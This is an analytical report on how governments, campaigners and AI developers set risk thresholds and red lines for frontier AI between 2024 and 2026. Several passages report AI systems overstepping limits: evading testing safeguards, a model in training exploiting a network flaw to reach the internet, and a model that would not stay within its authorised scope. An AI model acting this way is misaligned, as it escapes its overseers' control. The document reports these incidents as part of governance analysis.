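Scientists from China and Western countries proposed red lines for AI in Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit. They met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose participants have included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The Beijing statement lists five things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks, or consistently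 mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Like the Berkeley thresholds, these prohibitions depend on words such as "substantially". To decide whether a model has "substantially" helped someone design a weapon, an evaluator needs a measure of uplift and a limit, so even an absolute ban requires someone to set a threshold. The ban on self-copying is clearer, because it depends on whether a human has approved the copying.

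Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, developers should demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This is a very high standard. If a model never crosses a line in 3,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. With a million similar requests a day, that would allow up to 1,000 failures daily. A mathematical proof would be much stronger, but researchers do not know how to produce one for today's large models. Governments would have to either block most advanced models or relax the standard and accept ordinary tests, which provide much less than a guarantee.

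The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, took a less absolute approach. It and several partners held a consultation before the Paris summit and published the results in January 2025. According to Raman and colleagues, the report called for concrete thresholds to supplement the companies' voluntary commitments. It recommended that the summit's participants and the network of safety institutes produce a roadmap for developers and evaluators. The proposal would have made institutes that already tested models responsible for verification, but the leaders in Paris did not take it up.

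### The yellow and red lines of the Shanghai framework

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets red lines, which are thresholds of intolerable risk, and yellow lines, which are early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, and the developer may deploy it with routine monitoring. If a model is between the two lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control deployment. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

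Unlike the Berkeley table, the framework states a consequence for each zone. A model's zone depends on what the model can do, who might cause harm and where people will use it, so a model with a dangerous capability could be in a lower zone if few people had access to it.

The laboratory tested a range of recent models against these lines and reported that none had crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone, and said more detailed work was needed. This uncertainty is a weakness in an early warning system, because a developer can't respond to a warning if its tests don't show whether a model is in the yellow zone. The laboratory also helped write the lines and ran the tests itself, so its results are not an independent check on the framework.

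In the Berkeley paper, Raman and colleagues apply the word "intolerable" to an increase that Anthropic had treated as a warning. The Shanghai framework instead separates the warning level from the intolerable level. This gives developers time to react, but they may also keep deploying a model as it becomes more dangerous.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The largest campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began on 22 September 2025. It asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable" red lines with robust enforcement. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* lists Hinton, Bengio, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the signatories.

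The campaign wanted the agreement to build on voluntary corporate commitments and hold every provider of advanced AI to shared thresholds instead of the individual limits of the Seoul commitments. But the signatories did not specify what governments should prohibit. The encyclopedia entry *Global call for AI red lines* mentions several possibilities, including lethal autonomous weapons, AI systems that replicate themselves, the use of AI in nuclear warfare, social scoring and mass surveillance.

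Some of these red lines prohibit behaviours by an AI system, even if a user asks for them, while others prohibit ways of using a system. The difference affects how inspectors would detect a breach. To enforce a ban on self-replication, they would need access to the model and a reliable test. Tests of the model would reveal very little about breaches of a ban on social scoring, so inspectors would need to examine how a government or company makes decisions about people.

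Leaving the list open probably made it easier to collect signatures. People who disagree about autonomous weapons can still agree that some limit is necessary. But governments that took up the campaign would have had to decide where to draw the lines.

Critics doubted that governments would agree in time. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argued that rapid progress might become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction were too great to ignore. A commissioner of the Global Council for Responsible AI, which runs a separate red lines project, accepted the aim but wrote in Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* that red lines must become technical requirements that independent evaluators can test. A company's promise of human oversight, for example, does not show that anyone can interrupt its system.

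### What followed in 2026

Political support grew in September 2026. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines in a speech to the Human Rights Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Its supporters included 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

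The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluations. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

Under this proposal, governments would meet to decide what to do when a model crossed a threshold. This is much weaker than a prohibition, but it could still be useful if the institution had independent evidence and could call the meeting before a model's release. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement is not binding and does not specify the technical thresholds. The signatories did not include Britain, France, or the two countries where most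 of the leading developers are based, the United States and China.

Aguirre (2026) responded in *Statement* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

The leaders had cited recent cases in which AI systems evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. These incidents may have helped bring the governments together, which would be consistent with Chatham House's argument, but they did not produce agreement on a single red line.

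On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron convened a remote meeting of governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the developers committed to disclosing known risks and providing ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go in a public directory. The directory might help outsiders compare models, but the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and the Libnanews report mentions no level of risk at which a company would have to stop.

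The Global Call's deadline was the end of 2026. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a new appeal from the UN secretary-general. Its timetable would end almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline.

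## What developers declared intolerable, and what they did when models came close

The original sixteen signatories had promised to publish safety frameworks, with thresholds, by the Paris summit of February 2025, so they could not wait for governments or campaigners to agree on a limit.

### How many companies published a framework

The count closest to the deadline comes from an early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, written before OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. It lists eleven companies with published policies. Ten were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was still a draft. The eleventh, Magic, had joined three days before the summit.

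By December 2025, METR had added only Nvidia to its count of signatories with frontier safety frameworks, bringing the total to twelve of twenty. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai had not published a framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, published in June 2026, therefore counts these eight as having failed to honour their commitment. They include all three Chinese signatories, and the Shanghai framework, with its yellow and red lines, came from a laboratory that had not signed the commitments.

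METR compared the twelve published frameworks and found that nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. All twenty signatories had promised both kinds of halt as a last resort. METR's comparison does not show whether the thresholds are set at the right level.

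### Why developers chose capability thresholds

On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, the industry body for frontier developers explained their preference. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to harm, but objects to them on practical grounds. AI developers lack the data on past failures that aviation regulators have, may face failures that nobody has seen before, and cannot easily model how people will use a general-purpose system.

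The forum also thought that setting a risk threshold would require many parties to have difficult discussions about values. It called capability thresholds "an effective compromise" because capabilities are easier to measure than risks and more closely related to danger than training compute. It conceded that these thresholds can fail to account for how people use a system after release.

The argument about measurement is sound, and Koessler and colleagues make much the same one. But the forum defines a capability threshold as a capability at which a model without mitigations "may pose unacceptable levels of risk to society". A developer has to decide how much risk is unacceptable to apply that definition, so capability thresholds require the discussion about values just as much. In practice, each developer decided for itself how much risk was unacceptable.

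Meta used a different approach, which the forum calls outcome-based. It names catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to them, and asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario. One outcome is the spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In a matching scenario, a small group of such people can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures.

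The forum calls these outcomes "the intolerable threshold", which is close to the Seoul text's wording. But a list of outcomes does not define how high a risk of causing them a company may take. The word "uniquely" is also open to dispute, because a model that gives the same help as a competitor's may not be unique.

### What the frameworks cover

The table summarises seven of the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

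| Developer | Dangers covered | What a threshold describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons and automated AI research, with cyber operations under observation | What the model can do, or help people of a given skill to do |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" capabilities |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | "Critical Capability Levels", some worded as added expected harm |
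| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Four levels of capability, from low to critical |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Results on quantitative benchmarks |
| Nvidia | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and manipulation, unlawful discrimination at scale | A risk score from 1 to 5 |

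Most frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many cover automated AI research. Cohere's instead concerns malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. This focus fits its chief executive's view in 2024 that companies should prioritise the most likely problems. METR found no capability threshold in the framework and no condition for halting development or deployment, so nothing in it would trigger the Seoul promise not to deploy.

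In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it selects risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The last condition matches the argument for setting limits on pandemics before biased lending. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its rules on how people may use its products. It placed nuclear and radiological dangers in a research category for risks that do not yet meet its criteria. A model that could help someone build a radiological weapon might therefore cross a threshold at Anthropic or Google DeepMind but none at OpenAI.

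Even when two companies cover the same danger, a model could cross one company's threshold but not the other's. For example, it might substantially help a biology graduate make a known pathogen but be useless to someone who has taken only an introductory course.

- Anthropic's threshold concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, so the model would probably cross it.
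- OpenAI's High level concerns novices with a basic relevant background, so the model would probably cross that too.
- Microsoft would rate the model high but not critical, because its critical level requires help for a low-skilled person or a highly dangerous new threat.
- G42's threshold concerns a person with "only introductory biology experience", so the model might pass.
- Google DeepMind would have to judge whether the help adds expected harm "at severe scale".

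The companies also measure the help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as competitors release better models. This avoids the problem Raman and colleagues identified, in which each new model adds only a little to the last.

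Some frameworks include numbers, but these seldom measure harm. xAI's document describes quantitative thresholds that the company "may utilize". Anyone with the same test can check a benchmark score, but the score doesn't measure the probability that people will be hurt. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Nvidia's scores determine who must examine a model. At 1 or 2, engineers document their test results. At 3, they also document the mitigations and review them periodically. A score of 4 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of a business unit, and a score of 5 requires approval from an independent committee. No score rules out a model by itself, because the committee can approve a 5.

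### The missing explanation of the level

The frameworks replace the Seoul text's "intolerable" with phrases that are no more precise. Anthropic's safeguards were meant to reduce risk to "acceptable levels", and OpenAI's must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Amazon's thresholds concern "severe public safety risks", and Google DeepMind's concern "heightened risk of severe harm".

Google DeepMind comes closest to explaining why its thresholds are where they are. It analyses the main foreseeable ways in which a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. Critics could dispute a threshold by showing that a weaker model could cause such harm. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds on the grounds that they are flexible while the science is young. Both companies explain when to add safeguards, but not how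 much risk may remain afterwards.

Outside researchers have criticised the same gap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their thresholds and concluded that the companies had set them "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". Companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company with weak or vague thresholds can also claim to have kept much the same promises as a stricter competitor, which puts pressure on the competitor to relax its own.

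Anterola and colleagues tried to translate the companies' wording into common measures. For cyberattacks, they estimated the expected harm with and without AI, much as Murray and colleagues had done. They found that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a shared minimum looks feasible there. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It wrote in an earlier version of its policy that the exact threshold was "not clear at present", and it dropped the category in the February 2026 version.

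Anterola and colleagues' figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the choice of data. They start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If a regulator called a 1% increase intolerable, the limit would be $5 billion a year using the worldwide estimate and $166 million using the FBI figure, a thirtyfold difference. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any number.

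*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a separate analysis of the signatories' cyber thresholds, recommends combining capability tests with analysis of likely attackers and the damage they could do.

### Claude Opus 4 and the biological threshold

Comparing the texts of policies cannot show whether a threshold changes what a company does. Anthropic had to apply its own threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy arranged safeguards in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASL), and ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that the model had reached this threshold, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It strengthened protection of the model's weights and made it harder to trick the model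 into answering forbidden requests, known as "jailbreaking".

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was concerned that a user might try to make a virus similar to COVID or an unusually dangerous strain of influenza. Anthropic's modelling suggested this might be possible.

In this case, the published threshold determined the model's safeguards rather than whether Anthropic could release it. Other companies acted similarly. According to an announcement from the International AI Safety Report (2026), several developers released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

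Acting as soon as a company cannot rule out a crossing is a cautious rule that puts the burden of proof on the company and avoids the need for a precise measurement. But it works only if the company has also defined the next threshold, where stronger measures would apply. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of its approach, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete reported that the policy in force when Claude Opus 4 appeared did not fulfil this promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4, but these were high-level descriptions without the detailed warning tests it had promised.

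### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy promised to pause the training of more powerful models if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed this promise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

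Anthropic's main argument was about competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also argued that the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. A board member, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

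Anthropic also argued that its thresholds had not worked as intended. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian account of the change, explains that some models had come close to critical levels, but no one could establish whether they had crossed them. Biological tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one. This made it hard to use the thresholds as clear red lines to win over the public and other governments. The US government had meanwhile begun to favour competitiveness over regulation, so Anthropic did not expect a strict federal law soon.

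Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish regular Risk Reports, some with outside review, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals. It also separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

METR's policy director, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, feared that giving up "binary thresholds" could produce a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually without triggering an alarm. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on. He expected this to make future agreements harder, between companies and with governments. In a second post, thezvi observed that Anthropic could change the new policy at any time, so its value depends on trust in the company. He also cited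 a test from the commentator Peter Wildeford, who proposed that Anthropic's experiment in self-governance has largely failed if the company does not follow its own recommendations for the industry, at least while it is ahead.

The company's two arguments support different changes. If tests cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company needs better tests, a clearer threshold or a rule for doubtful cases, such as the one it applied to Claude Opus 4. It could make any of these changes without giving up the pause.

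The argument about competition is a reason to give up the pause, since pausing alone may not make the world safer. But the least careful competitor would then in effect set the limit, which would no longer be a level of intolerable risk. If a competitor released a model that added one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, Anthropic could continue with a comparable model that added the same risk, even if it would have refused to do so the day before. The Seoul text allows companies' approaches to evolve if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did.

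The new system has produced some results that outsiders can follow. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. It reported reaching this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with reward schemes that had run from April to September. Unlike many thresholds, the goal had a date and a standard of success. But Anthropic assessed its own result, and better detection of jailbreaks does not show how many remain.

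### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks, with little or no human guidance.

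In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra had performed so strongly in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release.

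On 1 September, in the post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

The threshold clearly influenced how OpenAI handled the model, but the decision to release it depended on a separate judgement that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Under OpenAI's rules, "Critical" is a point at which more safeguards become necessary, although the name may suggest that the risk has become intolerable.

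That judgement could well have been correct. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's expected harm by a factor for how widely people can use it, which is 1 for public access through a developer's service. Suppose, with invented figures, that Astra would add $2 billion a year to cyber damage if everyone could use all its abilities. If limiting these to vetted testers reduced the factor to 0.05, the added damage would fall to $100 million. If thieves published the weights and the factor rose to 3, it would be $6 billion. The model would be at the Critical level in all three cases. An outsider who knows only the level cannot tell which case applies, or which of these amounts OpenAI would consider too much.

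OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework, much of which dated from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The changes OpenAI announced at the time made its practice stricter, although revising thresholds just as models reach them invites the suspicion that a company is loosening them. It added monitoring throughout development, introduced safeguards earlier and paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI described these measures as part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely a response to the attack on Hugging Face.

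### Models held back without a clear threshold

OpenAI went further with Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

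The thresholds in the 2025 framework do not appear to have decided this outcome. They cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement, while the reported problem was the model's tendency to exceed its authority. The framework's closest entries, such as "Undermining Safeguards", were research categories, to which OpenAI did not yet apply its High and Critical levels. OpenAI withheld this model over a danger for which the framework set no such threshold, but released another that had crossed its highest published threshold for cyberattacks.

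On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

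The November post describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and OpenAI has introduced safety cases. At each stage, the company assesses whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. This approach covers more dangers than a list of capabilities can, including ones nobody foresaw when writing the framework. It also relies more on judging what is sufficient, which raises the same question as "intolerable" did in Seoul.

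Google has changed its approach too. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, reported on 23 September that Google had revised its framework to add "tracked tiers" below the red lines for CBRN weapons and misalignment, and to raise security requirements for three types of dangerous capability. A week later, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model, assesses it against both the critical levels and the new tracked levels. The tracked tiers resemble the yellow lines of the Shanghai framework and give Google a formal reason to act before a model reaches a red line.

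### The threshold that Anthropic declared it had met

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records that the company revised two of its thresholds that year. One concerns new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, and the other concerns the automation of AI research. A company would meet the second if AI-assisted research doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Unlike most thresholds in the companies' frameworks, this one is based on a number, and outsiders with enough access can try to measure it.

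METR did so, using a private version of the August report, other internal data and interviews with staff, all provided by Anthropic. Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information from what METR's researchers published. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researchers estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. The central estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, and the range extended well above and below it.

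The result also depends on whether an evaluator counts all the acceleration or only the part due to AI. METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the pace of progress has doubled, the full acceleration meets the threshold. But if AI accounts for 60% of the increase, AI alone has made research 1.6 times as fast, which does not meet it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

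Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing with the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the day before the filing, the company had published an assessment concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

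A threshold that a company meets because of a trend fits awkwardly with the Seoul commitments, under which a company withholds a particular "model or system" whose risk is too high. The company may have no single model to withhold. It could slow its research instead, but the commitments do not specify by how much.

Outsiders also cannot fully check the finding, because Anthropic removed some of the evidence that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

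### Anthropic pauses after all

On 30 November 2026, twenty days after that filing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

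Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises his reasons for the delay, which would give Anthropic time to secure the new model's weights and improve its alignment. The company would also hold back new releases until it was better at detecting misuse. No safety or security incident had triggered the delay. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before a newly trained model that advances the frontier may help with research on future models, except for safety work.

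The research threshold may have contributed to these decisions, since the waiting period addresses the same danger. But Amodei's stated reasons for the delay and the pause concern whether safeguards were ready, which was the condition for pausing in the policy Anthropic had abandoned nine months earlier. The company was now doing something close to what that policy would have required, but it decided the timing and length itself.

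The pause weakens the argument that a company cannot slow down alone. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker noted that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected to the legal limits on AI development that Amodei proposed alongside the pause. He argued that Amodei had ignored who would control the regulators, and that rules for the largest developers would let those companies shape the law.

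Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, so it has no fixed probability. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He accepts that no one can reduce the risks to zero, but thinks the right choices can make them "very small". He gives no figure for this in his argument. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the training delay.

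## Who sets the level in the laws and codes of 2025 and 2026

While companies were writing and revising their frameworks, legislators in Europe, the United States and South Korea turned some of the Seoul promises into legal duties. The table shows how far each law or code took the choice of risk level away from companies.

| Instrument | Who names the dangers? | Who fixes the amount of harm? | Who fixes the tolerated probability? | Who judges the justification? |
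|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Company | Company | Company | Nobody outside the company |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | The Code lists four, and the company must look for others | Company | Company | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Legislature | Legislature | Company | Nobody judges the level, but the attorney general can penalise violations |
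| New York's RAISE bill, as passed in June 2025 | Legislature | Legislature | A court, by deciding what is "unreasonable" | Attorney general and court |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Legislature | Legislature | Company | A new state office enforces the law, but the law gives it no level to apply |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | Company | Company | Company | The science ministry receives the results |

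California and New York fixed the dangers and the amount of harm, which are easy to write into a statute, and left the tolerated probability to developers. The EU listed some dangers but fixed no amount of harm, and South Korea fixed neither. No instrument in the table sets a tolerated probability.

### The EU's rules on acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". These are risks with a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale, but the Act does not define "significant" in deaths or euros. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Independent experts drafted the code, which the Commission calls voluntary. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that its safety chapter would concern only about five to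 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the text.

A company that signs the Code must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other risks, drawing on examples such as major accidents, discrimination and threats to privacy. Under the Seoul text, a company could avoid setting a threshold for pandemics by not treating them as a severe risk, but the Code removes that option for its signatories.

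For each of the four risks, the company defines "systemic risk tiers", which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, though the company may add other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. This rule would have prevented a problem Anthropic had in 2025, when it reached one safety level without having fully defined the next. GPT-6 Astra reached the highest level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework, so under the Code OpenAI would need to define a higher one.

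The company must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, and justify why this method ensures that they are acceptable. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. Crossing a tier does not by itself determine whether the company may release the model, which avoids the conflict between paragraphs II and IV of the Seoul commitments.

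The company must also show that the overall risk is acceptable. If it tolerated a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from each of the four listed risks, it would also have to defend the total of about four in 10,000.

The Code does not say what "acceptable" means. Its glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria a company uses to decide whether risks are acceptable, and the company must justify those criteria by showing that they keep risks acceptable. This is circular unless someone supplies an outside standard.

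The Code requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, which the Seoul text left optional. The estimate may be a range of percentages matched with a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". A company could therefore comply without publishing, or even calculating, a number that could be compared with a limit.

### The safety margin

When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must allow a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests understated its abilities, or users find ways around the safeguards.

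Suppose a company's tier begins where 30% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with the model's help. In its tests, 20% succeed. The company adds five percentage points because its past tests have understated models' abilities, and four more for improvements it expects to make after release. The total is 29%, so the model stays below the tier. A more cautious company with the same results might add eight points instead of five for weak tests, bringing the total to 32% and putting the model in the tier.

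The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". Both companies must consider the errors and explain the margin they choose, which is more than the Seoul text required, but they could reach opposite conclusions about identical models.

### The AI Office as judge

Each company must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, its full framework and a report on each model. The report must justify in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the company decided to proceed. If outside evaluators or governments influenced the decision, the company must say so. Under the Seoul commitments, a company could describe its procedure without giving reasons for the result.

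The AI Office could do little with these reports at first because, although the rules applied from 2 August 2025, the Commission could request information, demand access to models or order recalls only from 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Under the AI Act, the Commission can now require a company to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

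Signing the Code does not protect a company from this scrutiny, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence that the company has complied with the Act. The AI Office could therefore reject a signatory's justification. If it accepted one company's reasons and rejected another's, it would begin to set a level of tolerable risk case by case, much as courts clarify a vague legal standard.

Outsiders might not learn where that level was. Companies have to publish only summaries, from which they can remove sensitive commercial information, and only as far as is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks. The AI Office would also need enough experts to challenge companies on technical questions. The chairs supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that it had nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

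### How the EU drafts changed

The Code came close to giving the AI Office a formal role in setting the level. The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, used the language of the Seoul commitments. Companies were to define at least one tier at which the risk "would be considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The drafters did not know what the tiers should be, and asked readers whether a standard or consensus was forming.

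That draft also resembled the British scheme in requiring companies to keep risks below an intolerable level and describe how they would reduce them further. However, it allowed a company to set conditions under which a cost-benefit analysis could justify going ahead with a model it would otherwise have held back. HSE would not normally accept such an argument for a risk in its top band.

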